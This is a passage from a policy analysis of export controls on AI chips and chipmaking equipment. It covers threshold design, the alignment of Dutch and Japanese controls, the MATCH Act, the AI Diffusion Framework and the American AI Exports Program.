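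A relative threshold addresses this by keeping buyers a set distance behind the best chip available. Arquilla proposed something similar in 1996, a "moving preclusive limit" that would follow the predictable advance of the technology. The H200 policy resembles one in practice, since Nvidia's newer chips remained off limits. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The H200 has 44% of the B200's TPP, so nine H200s provide about as much computing power as four B200s, though they use more electricity and are harder to connect. A relative threshold therefore needs a quantity limit too, like the one in the January 2026 policy or the country caps that Washington has considered for other buyers.

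Governments could also tie the limit to the best chip that China can make in quantity. Supporters would say that blocking slower chips only helps Huawei find customers. Opponents would answer that China makes too few chips, so even imports no better than its own would add to its supply. India's experience supports both sides. India built its own supercomputer while American officials spent years reviewing an export application from Cray. Trade advocates saw a lost sale and a new competitor, while supporters of controls saw a four-year delay in India's nuclear weapons work.

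For a group that wants to deny compute, a fixed chip threshold with an annual review and a limit on the total TPP any buyer can obtain seem best. The review would exempt consumer products from licensing before applications for them overwhelmed the system. The limit on total TPP would matter more than the chip threshold, because buyers cannot get around it by clustering chips below the threshold.

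### Who should be able to change the number

The agreement with Japan required both governments to approve changes, according to Arquilla. But the United States announced its tiers in October 1995 without hearing from Japan, which had still not agreed when Arquilla wrote. A partner in that position can protest, as Japan had in 1993, or accept the new thresholds. If it keeps stricter limits alone, its companies lose the sales.

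From late 1997, Congress delayed some threshold increases until six months after the president had justified them in writing. This gave legislators time to object, but a computer company told them that its products lasted only 18 months on average, so the wait could take up a third of a product's life. If a parliament has to approve every new threshold, updates will usually come too late.

Requiring consensus lets a few members block a change the rest want, as happened in the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1998, when two governments held back 31 others. But it also protects each member from a relaxation it considers dangerous. If a limit is too strict, companies lose sales until the group corrects it, whereas a chip that has reached a rival's data centre will stay there. A group could therefore let a majority tighten a limit for a renewable one-year term, but require every major supplier to agree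 before anyone loosened one. Licensing officials could handle routine changes to the formula, while ministers would decide whether to allow a country to buy a faster chip than any the group already sold it.

Under such a rule, the United States could not have offered H200s to China without asking Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. An American president is unlikely to accept that, since he can now trade chips for minerals or a better summit. Authority over the thresholds has also shifted within the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, so partners may not know which department to negotiate with.

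A more modest rule would require each member to give the others notice, perhaps 60 days, before relaxing a limit, and to explain which military or AI uses the change would make easier. The American president could still allow the chips to be sold, but his partners would have time to object or to decide whether to keep refusing sales of their own.

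## Bringing partners' export controls into line

A US export control can bind a Dutch or Japanese exporter in two ways. The exporter's government can adopt the same control in its own law, or American law can apply to goods made and sold entirely abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used both methods on makers of chipmaking equipment. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which relies much more on applying American law abroad.

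### What each government's law allows

Most partners built their export control laws around the multilateral regimes, which mainly supply lists of items and rules against weapons of mass destruction. The March 2025 CSIS study found that partners can usually add their own items but have much weaker powers over buyers, uses and services.

| Government | Items outside the regimes' lists | Named buyers | Uses | Servicing |
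|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including for China as a whole | Entity List | Weapons, military uses and advanced chipmaking in China | Americans need a licence to help advanced Chinese factories |
| EU as a whole | Only what its members have accepted internationally | Only through sanctions | Weapons, military uses and some surveillance | Weapons-related help only |
| Netherlands | Yes, used in 2023 | Only through sanctions | As for the EU | As for the EU |
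| Germany | Yes, used in 2024 | Only through sanctions, though it can block a single dangerous deal | As for the EU | As for the EU |
| Japan | Yes, used in 2023 | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons and military uses | Weapons-related help only |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but narrower than the Entity List | Weapons and military uses | Weapons-related help, plus a separate law on industrial secrets |
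| Taiwan | Yes, with some controls on China as a whole | Yes, but narrower than the Entity List | Weapons and military uses | Weapons-related help, plus separate rules on helping China's chip industry |

The largest gap in allies' export controls is in restrictions on named buyers. The EU and its members have no equivalent of the US Entity List, so they have to use sanctions, which all 27 governments must approve. As of March 2025, no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies on such a list. Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list that June.

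Partners have similar powers over servicing to the United States but interpret them more narrowly. Like the United States, they control help with weapons of mass destruction, but they do not count repairs at an advanced Chinese chip factory as such help. South Korea and Taiwan partly fill the gap with other laws. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, South Korea has often used its law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, even where there was no link to weapons.

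Unlike Washington, which has the foreign direct product rule, no partner can control goods that its companies make abroad. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for sales of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the control. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could in principle do the same with a factory in Singapore or Malaysia.

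China has fewer gaps in its legal powers. It has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020, and can now control exports of an item to a single country, act against named foreign companies and apply its rules abroad.

### Whether the Netherlands and Japan can go beyond Wassenaar

CSIS has published two conflicting accounts of Dutch and Japanese export control powers. Its 2025 study describes controls that both countries placed on equipment no multilateral regime covered. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a spring 2026 critique of the MATCH Act by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, misstates the law by saying that neither government can unilaterally control anything outside the Wassenaar lists.

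The EU's export control law, Regulation 2021/821, has a common list of dual-use items that follows the international regimes. Article 9 allows a member state to prohibit exports of dual-use items not on the list, or to require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the European Commission and the other members but does not need their permission. The Netherlands cited Article 9 when it issued its rule on chipmaking equipment in June 2023.

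Other members can then use the Dutch list. Under Article 10, an exporter needs a German licence for an item on the list if German officials tell the exporter that the item may be meant for a use that threatens public security. German officials can therefore apply the Dutch list case by case without writing their own, but it does not bind German companies automatically.

Japan's power to control exports comes from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires a licence for goods and destinations that the government specifies in the interest of international peace and security. In 2023 the trade ministry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment by revising an ordinance, without a new act of parliament. Japan belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the arrangement's control lists are a minimum, and members may control more.

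The critique is more convincing when it argues that a permanent group controlling DUV lithography would need a lot of legislative work in both countries. Article 9 covers items, so it gives the Dutch government no obvious way to ban all sales to SMIC or to stop a Dutch engineer from repairing a machine there. Both governments also prefer to act through multilateral regimes, partly because a list shared by many countries exposes them less to Chinese anger. These are obstacles to what Congress now wants, but they did not prevent the 2023 controls.

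### The understanding of 2023

After the United States introduced export controls in October 2022, American, Japanese and Dutch officials negotiated for about three months and reached an understanding in late January 2023. They never published it, so its terms have to be inferred from the measures that Japan and the Netherlands announced in March.

Japan's rule covers 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, heating, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch rule covers fewer products, mainly some deposition tools and the better immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer. Both rules apply in principle to every destination, and neither names China. Japan, however, made licences easier to get for 42 friendly countries and territories.

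Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would leave three gaps. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese factories. Their governments would not restrict named companies, as the US does through its Entity List. They also would not control supplies for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking equipment. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore keep selling things that their American competitors could not.

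The three governments also differed in how they treated licence applications, so even with identical control lists they could approve very different sales. American officials at the time presumed that applications to sell controlled chips to China should be refused, which made the licence requirement close to a ban. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would make no such presumption.

The delay also gave Chinese buyers time, and a reason, to order equipment before the partners' rules took effect. Japan's rule took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rule in September, nine and eleven months after the American one. A Financial Times analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of that growth would probably have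 happened anyway, because China was also building ordinary chip factories.

Both governments later widened their controls. In 2024 Japan extended its controls to electron microscopes used to analyse chips and to technology for a newer type of transistor. The Netherlands added two older immersion DUV models in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

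Several of these later additions came from "Wassenaar minus one", the informal way around Russia's veto. Like-minded governments agree among themselves on the text of a new entry, and each adds it to its national list. This can also save time, since adding an item to Wassenaar's own lists can take up to three years even when members are willing.

Quantum computing shows how partners can align their export controls without giving Russia a say. By mid-2024, Spain, France, Britain and Canada had all begun restricting exports of quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of such a machine, in almost the same words. They declined to explain the threshold. An exporter in any of these countries now faces much the same technical test.

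But the countries share only the definition. No common body checks that they adopt it on the same day, and a government that refuses a licence cannot stop another from granting one. The method has also spread most easily to products with few customers in China, such as quantum computers, which brought in far less money than DUV machines in 2024.

### Rewards for equivalent controls

In September 2024 BIS added quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other advanced items to the American control list. It also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls. Exporters can use it to send a listed item without an American licence to a country that BIS recognises as having an equivalent control on that item. BIS judges each item separately, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for an etching tool.

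Some partners received a larger reward that December, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to much more chipmaking equipment made abroad but exempted shipments from some 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea was not exempted, and its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory came under the American rule even when a Korean company sold them directly from Korea. CSIS notes that Seoul might win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

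These exemptions are valuable because a Dutch company, for example, can apply for a licence in The Hague, to officials who answer to its own parliament, without describing its customers to the government of its American competitors. But they mostly relieve partners of burdens that Washington created. Partners get no compensation for lost sales, and BIS can withdraw an exemption by changing its regulations.

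### One Dutch machine under American law

Suppose, for example, that SMIC wants to buy ASML's Twinscan NXT:1980i, an immersion DUV machine, for an advanced chip factory in Shanghai. ASML assembles the machine in Veldhoven, and no part of the sale passes through the United States.

Before November 2023, ASML could ship its 1980i immersion lithography machine to China without a Dutch or American licence. Dutch controls then covered immersion machines that could align one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.50 nanometres, and the 1980i is slightly less accurate. American law normally applies to a foreign product sent to China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, and the 1980i was below that threshold.

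In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to lithography machines with an accuracy of 2.40 nanometres or better, which included ASML's 1980i. It also cut the threshold for American content from 25% to zero for these machines when they were going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US rules. But BIS made an exception if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands added the 1980i and a similar model to its list in September 2024, and ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government for a licence instead of the American one.

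The foreign direct product rule brings the machine under American law by another route. In the version of December 2024, BIS asks three things:

1. Is the product a type of chipmaking equipment that the rule covers? An immersion DUV machine is.
2. Does it depend on American technology? The 1980i contains chips, and under the rule any chip made with American machines counts as American. CSIS concludes that this takes in effectively every chip on earth.
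3. Is it going to China or to another restricted destination or buyer? SMIC's factory qualifies.

The 1980i meets all three conditions, so it is subject to American export law even though it has never been in America. But the Netherlands is on the list of exempt countries, so ASML does not need an American licence under this rule. It does need a Dutch licence, which Dutch officials can grant or refuse.

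Some American rules still apply to the machine despite the exemption. ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, so the United States can directly control the export of the light sources. Because of the American rule on servicing, ASML told its American staff in October 2022 to stop serving Chinese customers, but their Dutch colleagues could continue.

BIS could end the exemption by removing the Netherlands from the list. ASML would then need an American licence for the same sale, and American officials would presumably refuse it. If ASML shipped the machine anyway, Washington could fine it, prosecute employees within reach of American courts, or cut off the light sources and other American parts it needs to build new machines. So far BIS has decided whether to keep the exemption, but under the MATCH Act Congress would decide instead.

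### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. It mainly targets a class of equipment and a group of Chinese factories.

The equipment includes anything for chipmaking that China and other "countries of concern" do not produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would draw up the full list, but the bill already names all immersion DUV machines, whatever their accuracy. It also names tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory, for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt. Companies could not sell any of these to anyone in China except existing foreign-owned factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

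The second target is any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. It also includes any factory, whatever it makes, that belongs to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. Officials would have to block nearly everything bound for these plants, including foreign products with any American content. The bill also covers companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with the named ones. This part of the definition does not require the factory to be in China, so read literally it would also cover a European plant whose owner has a joint venture with Hua Hong.

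The bill also addresses the gap that lets ASML's Dutch engineers service machines where its American engineers cannot. "Servicing" includes repairs, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. Lithography machines need constant servicing, so ending it would gradually disable equipment that China has already bought, which a ban on exporting new machines cannot do.

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to identify the equipment and factories. They would ask every friendly country that makes the equipment or its components to adopt matching controls, including Germany, which supplies optics. After 150 days they would have to certify to Congress that all these countries had complied, or name those that had not. They would then have to extend American controls to the exports of each country named, either through the foreign direct product rule or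 by restricting what its companies could do with American parts. They could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the partner was already taking concrete steps.

On 20 April Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It is less strict about timing but more explicit about how to compel partners.

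| | Text of 2 April | Replacement of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for partners | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest date for American action | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licences for the targeted factories | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Partners' existing exemptions | Not mentioned | Removal named as one way to extend controls |

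The replacement lists parts that might serve as chokepoints, including DUV light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. It would also have BIS write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to set out their obligations and the penalties, so that none could later claim not to have known. Another clause states that Congress is not directing officials to impose controls on American companies alone while partners' controls are weaker in practice, a situation American toolmakers have complained about since 2022.

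### Its route through Congress

Different committees handle export controls in the House and the Senate, and this affected the MATCH Act's progress. In the House, the bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee. In the Senate, the Banking Committee has a say, and its chairman, Tim Scott, had to approve the text before negotiators could put it in the annual defence bill. Legislators had moved in July to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its own on 16 June, so the two chambers had to negotiate a common text in the autumn.

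The doubts were greatest in the Senate. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said that the proposal was too broad and might have to wait for amendments, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+. But Scott approved all three bills in early December, just before leading a public hearing where senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version contained the MATCH Act and that Congress was on course to pass it within days.

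If the president signs the bill just before Christmas, a 150-day deadline would fall in May 2027 and a 240-day deadline in August. Few parliaments could write and pass a new export control law by May.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors note that the United States and its partners still make the best chipmaking equipment. In their view, China uses differences between allied controls to buy machines from one country that another would refuse to sell, and Chinese toolmakers use allied parts to learn how to replace those parts. Common rules would close those gaps and stop American companies from losing sales to allied competitors for no security benefit.

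Experience since 2022 supports much of this. Wolf identified the gaps in controls on servicing and on named buyers in February 2023, and more than three years of diplomacy have not closed them. China's imports rose sharply while partners prepared their controls, which is a reason to set a deadline. Earlier U.S. controls also support the focus on factories. For years Washington banned sales of top chips to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial companies, and shell companies passed the chips on to the military. A Dutch rule that relies on judging each buyer's honesty has the same weakness.

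The case for controls this broad is weaker. A group that wants to limit China's AI chips has an obvious reason to stop servicing SMIC's most advanced lines. But Hua Hong mainly makes older kinds of chips, so the sponsors need a separate argument for cutting off all its factories. They argue that a Chinese company can move equipment and skilled staff from an ordinary plant to an advanced one. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify controls on almost any manufacturer.

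### Objections from allies, analysts and Beijing

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its sovereignty argument is compatible with strict controls, several of which the Dutch have already adopted. They object to an American deadline and to American officials deciding whether Dutch law is good enough.

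The Dutch government has also put a lot of effort into stopping the bill. By late June its ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short time to discuss it, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after the talks. He went back in the week of the final text. According to EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026), Prime Minister Rob Jetten was due to join the talks a week later, by which time Congress might already have voted. Kenneth Manusama, a Dutch expert on the United States, told EenVandaag that international law allows Washington to pass such an act, but that it is unclear whether Washington has the power to make it work. European governments took a different view of international law during the 1982 pipeline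 dispute.

The European Commission objects to how export restrictions are being set. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in early December that allies should agree on them through consultation and not impose them on one another. The Commission also has an interest of its own, because it has been trying to coordinate national controls across the EU. An American measure aimed at one member would undermine that work and could leave the Netherlands to face Chinese retaliation alone.

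The 2026 CSIS paper makes the most detailed criticism. It points out that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals and has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. The bill would therefore give a weakened agency a few months to agree on hundreds of technical details with half a dozen countries. If it ran out of time, compulsion would follow automatically, even for willing partners. The paper adds that the bill conflicts with the White House's wish for calmer trade relations with China.

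A second criticism is that the controls could worsen a shortage of memory chips. Data centres were expected to take about 70% of the world's supply in 2026, and prices rose by around 90% in the first quarter alone. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend on ASML's machines, and if ASML suddenly had to stop servicing the machines, the two companies' output would fall and everyone would pay more. The sponsors want some of that fall in output, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory for its AI chips and CXMT is its most likely Chinese supplier. Governments that want to stop CXMT from supplying Huawei have to decide how much ordinary memory they are willing to lose.

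The critics and the sponsors also disagree about how to use a chokepoint. China's own lithography companies meet only about 1% of its needs, and the sponsors therefore want to stop selling now. The critics' paper argues for continued sales, because China will remain dependent as long as it can buy abroad and each ban gives Chinese equipment makers more customers. But Beijing has already decided to end the dependence, and since December 2025 it has required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Continued sales would not reverse that policy, though controls may speed it up.

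Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when legislators moved to add them to the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Toolmakers would also face conflicting demands from the American law and China's April 2026 rules against obeying foreign controls.

### Persuasion and compulsion

Persuasion and coercion are hard to compare cleanly because American persuasion has usually had some threat behind it. In the talks of 2022 and 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials knew that Washington could extend its own rules to their companies. Through negotiation, partners accepted controls on specific machines but not American-style limits on named buyers or servicing, and they took most of a year to introduce the controls.

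ASML's 1980i machine is the best evidence that pressure can achieve more. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of the machine and promised to give it up if the Dutch imposed their own controls, which they did eleven months later. The Dutch minister said that she had acted for security reasons, and that may well be true. But the American rule also changed her options. Without Dutch controls, ASML would still have needed an American licence for those exports, so by acting she returned the licensing decision to the Netherlands.

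That case involved only two older models, a legal power the Dutch already had and a government that broadly agreed about the risk. The MATCH Act would demand a policy of refusing licences for all of China, controls on named companies and limits on servicing. The Dutch government has publicly rejected the idea. It could meet the first demand under Article 9 by listing the equipment and refusing licences. For the others it would probably need new national legislation or EU sanctions, and a single member state could block the sanctions. The bill gives partners some flexibility by accepting controls with "the same practical effect", but American officials would decide what qualifies.

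Partners would be more likely to accept a narrower demand. The United States could first ask the Netherlands and Japan to control all immersion DUV machines, together with their spare parts and software, which both countries can do under existing law. This would also close much of the servicing gap, because servicing soon becomes difficult without parts and software. Limits on named Chinese companies could follow on a longer timetable, agreed with the EU as a whole.

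Partners also need to be sure that aligning will restore their control over their own exports. Under both April texts, American officials "may" lift US controls once a country has complied, but must reimpose them within 60 days of deciding that the country has weakened its own controls. If a Dutch minister asked parliament to give up ASML's sales to China on those terms, the minister could not promise that the American controls would end.

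## Giving partners access to American AI chips

Partners that give up sales to China will want something in return, and many want a secure supply of American AI chips. Washington can let companies sell the chips freely, license sales on conditions, set a quota for each country, or promote government-backed packages of American technology. American officials have used or planned all four since January 2025, and partners have had to adjust each time.

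### Four ways to sell chips

Under open sale, a company in a friendly country can order as many chips as it can pay for. This brings American companies the most revenue and offends nobody. But it leaves officials with no say over what happens to the chips after delivery, and nothing to offer a government in return for tightening its own controls.

Export licences let officials set conditions for each sale. In 2023 Washington began requiring them for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reports that after months of negotiation, the Emirati technology company G42 gave up its investments in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. This improved security, but officials could hardly repeat such a negotiation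 for every company in every country.

A quota limits how much computing power can go to a country, whoever buys it. It is the most direct way to keep most of the world's compute in the United States and its closest allies, and companies can plan around a published limit. The political drawback is that the US government has to rank its partners publicly.

When the government backs a package, American diplomats promote a complete system, from chips to applications, which can win customers and goodwill. Government backing adds no security by itself, because the chips still need whatever licence the export rules require.

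### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which combined licences and quotas, a week before it left office in January 2025. The framework required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, then exempted or limited buyers according to their country. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

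The top tier consisted of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could buy unlimited chips for use there. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states. BIS would normally approve sales to a middle-tier country until the country reached its quota, and refuse them after that.

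Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The largest allowances went to "validated end users", data-centre operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for universal status, which covered most of the world, while those from the middle tier could apply for national status, one country at a time. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips sold to either kind of operator did not count against the host country's quota.

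The framework set its limits in total processing performance (TPP). Dividing them by the H100's score of 15,832 gives the number of H100s each one allowed:

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,699 |
| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,899 |
| Country quota with a government agreement | up to 1,580 | 99,798 |
| National operator, start of 2025 | 633 | 39,982 |
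| National operator, end of 2026 | 4,273 | 269,881 |
| National operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,858 |

### What a middle-tier country could have built

The basic quota of about 50,000 H100s would have filled one large data centre, which would draw about 70 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The quota would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. It equals 0.3% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide.

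If one developer had used the whole quota for a 90-day training run, with the chips working at 40% of their top speed, it could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about seven times the usual outside estimate of the operations used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A country could have trained a capable model of its own this way, but it would have fallen steadily further behind the frontier, and its banks, hospitals and universities would have had to get chips elsewhere.

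Those other routes allowed far more chips than the quota. By 2027 a single national operator could have held almost 320,000 H100-equivalents in its home country, and American cloud companies could have added more. Under universal status, an American company had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States and could place up to 25% outside the top tier of countries, with no more than 7% in any one of them. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 140,000 in Poland, for example. Together, one national operator, one American company of that size and the basic quota add up to about 510,000, roughly ten times the figure that dominated discussion of the framework.

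The small-order exception would also have let thirty unrelated buyers, each importing its full allowance, together receive more chips in one year than the country quota allowed in three. BIS counted all of a parent company's subsidiaries as one buyer and wanted notice of any shipment above about 200 H100s, but smugglers could still have exploited the exception by using shell companies with no visible connection to each other.

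### Conditions for trusted operators

Operators had to meet the security standard that American agencies apply to cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor would check compliance every year. Operators also needed plans to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and ways to detect tampering. Twice a year they had to report where their chips were, and national operators had to provide a list of customers. National operators also had to show they could verify that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

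Operators also could not have ties to certain foreign militaries or intelligence services, and had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment and keep their own chips from supporting censorship, unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses. The most advanced closed models could be trained only in the United States and the top-tier countries, although operators elsewhere could adapt them using up to a quarter of the computation used in the original training.

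Officials already had reason to want most of these terms, since G42 had accepted several of them in its own deal. The framework made them a standard offer, so a company in Warsaw or New Delhi could read the conditions, estimate the cost and decide whether to apply, without months of talks in Washington.

### Why partners objected and Washington withdrew it

Ten EU members were in the top tier and 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, were in the middle one. This divided the EU's single market. A Polish company could not escape the limits by building its data centre in Germany, because the exemption depended on both where a buyer had its headquarters and where it used the chips. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded on the day of publication that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits and was no security risk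 to the United States.

Nineteen NATO members were also in the middle tier, so the United States had promised to defend countries that it did not trust with unlimited chips. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the start of a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest, and predicted that the framework would backfire. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that most middle-tier countries had no plans for data centres large enough to reach the limits, but a government can resent a low ranking even if the limit never affects it.

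American companies disagreed about the framework. Oracle called it the most destructive rule ever to hit its industry, and Nvidia also lobbied hard against it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it, calling it essential to competition with China and to stopping smugglers. These positions follow the companies' interests fairly closely. Nvidia sells chips and Oracle rents them out from data centres around the world, while Anthropic mainly uses them and would face less competition for supply if others could buy fewer.

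The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. Its main reasons were that the rules would burden American companies and stifle innovation, and that they would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The diplomatic reason was a good one, but the administration could have moved Poland and Portugal into the top tier and kept the rest of the framework. Dropping all of it also removed the published limits and standard conditions, so partners went back to negotiating case by case. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, noting that it had never enforced it.

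### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad. The department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October and began by asking the public how it should work, according to *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, a commentary by the law firm Mintz. In March 2026, the department invited groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, and it accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June.

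The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the terms for groups of companies that want to export American AI packages through the program. Each package must cover five layers: hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. An American company must lead the group, and Chinese companies cannot take part, even as subcontractors. Selected groups can get introductions to foreign governments, priority in licence reviews and referrals for federal loans, but the Commerce Department does not promise them a licence, financing or a customer.

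Two of the terms may make the packages less attractive to partners. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American. That could be difficult for servers with Taiwanese-made processors and Korean memory, depending on how officials count American design work. Also, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only for its home market. For example, a French developer's model could be the main model in a package for France, but not in one for Belgium.

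IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the department received 78 applications from companies, three times as many as it had expected, and that officials worried they had too few staff for their growing commercial diplomacy. The department had intended to decide on each proposal within about 80 days of receiving it, but it announced the first 33 groups on 16 November, 139 days after the application window closed.

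By then the administration had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in the programme's name. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, and that selection brings government support but no export contract. The programme's main result so far is therefore a list of approved sellers. A second phase, for groups formed around a single deal, opened for applications on 30 November.

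Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the government might approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The November list does little to address this concern. Salesforce, one of the companies selected, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The programme would achieve more by backing sales in countries where a Chinese offer might otherwise win, and the call for proposals gives such markets some preference.

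### The tiered draft of March 2026

While one part of the Commerce Department prepared to promote exports, BIS was drafting a new way to license them. Bloomberg reported the draft on 5 March 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes three levels, based on how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, a buyer wanted:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 could probably have avoided a full licence application, but only by meeting strict conditions, such as detailed customer checks and perhaps monitoring of the chips.
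- Larger buyers would have needed American approval before applying for a licence, and would probably have had to disclose their business model and customers.
- For more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

A GB300 does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as two and a half H100s, so the two limits correspond to roughly 2,500 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Both are higher than the nearest limits in the Diffusion Framework. But the draft reportedly applied to every country, so Germany and Japan would have lost the exemption that the Biden administration gave them. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, feared that the Trump administration would use the controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The investment condition supports his concern, because investing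 in American industry does nothing to stop a chip from reaching China.

A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views, and the administration withdrew it on 13 March. Three days later the Commerce Department announced the call for export packages.

The licensing rule now in force covers remote access and chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. BIS announced it on 16 November 2026, the same day the department named its 33 export groups, and issued it without first asking for comments, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The department can add countries to the list, and it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or lowering their status in the export control system.

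Promising to buy American products gives a partner little protection from export controls, as Malaysia's case shows. In October 2025, as part of a trade agreement with the United States, Malaysian companies committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aircraft equipment and data-centre equipment over five years. Thirteen months later they needed a licence for the most valuable of those products. Washington may have had good evidence of diversion through Malaysia, but a government considering a similar promise will notice that the licence requirement came after the commitment.

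### Faster access for Pax Silica members

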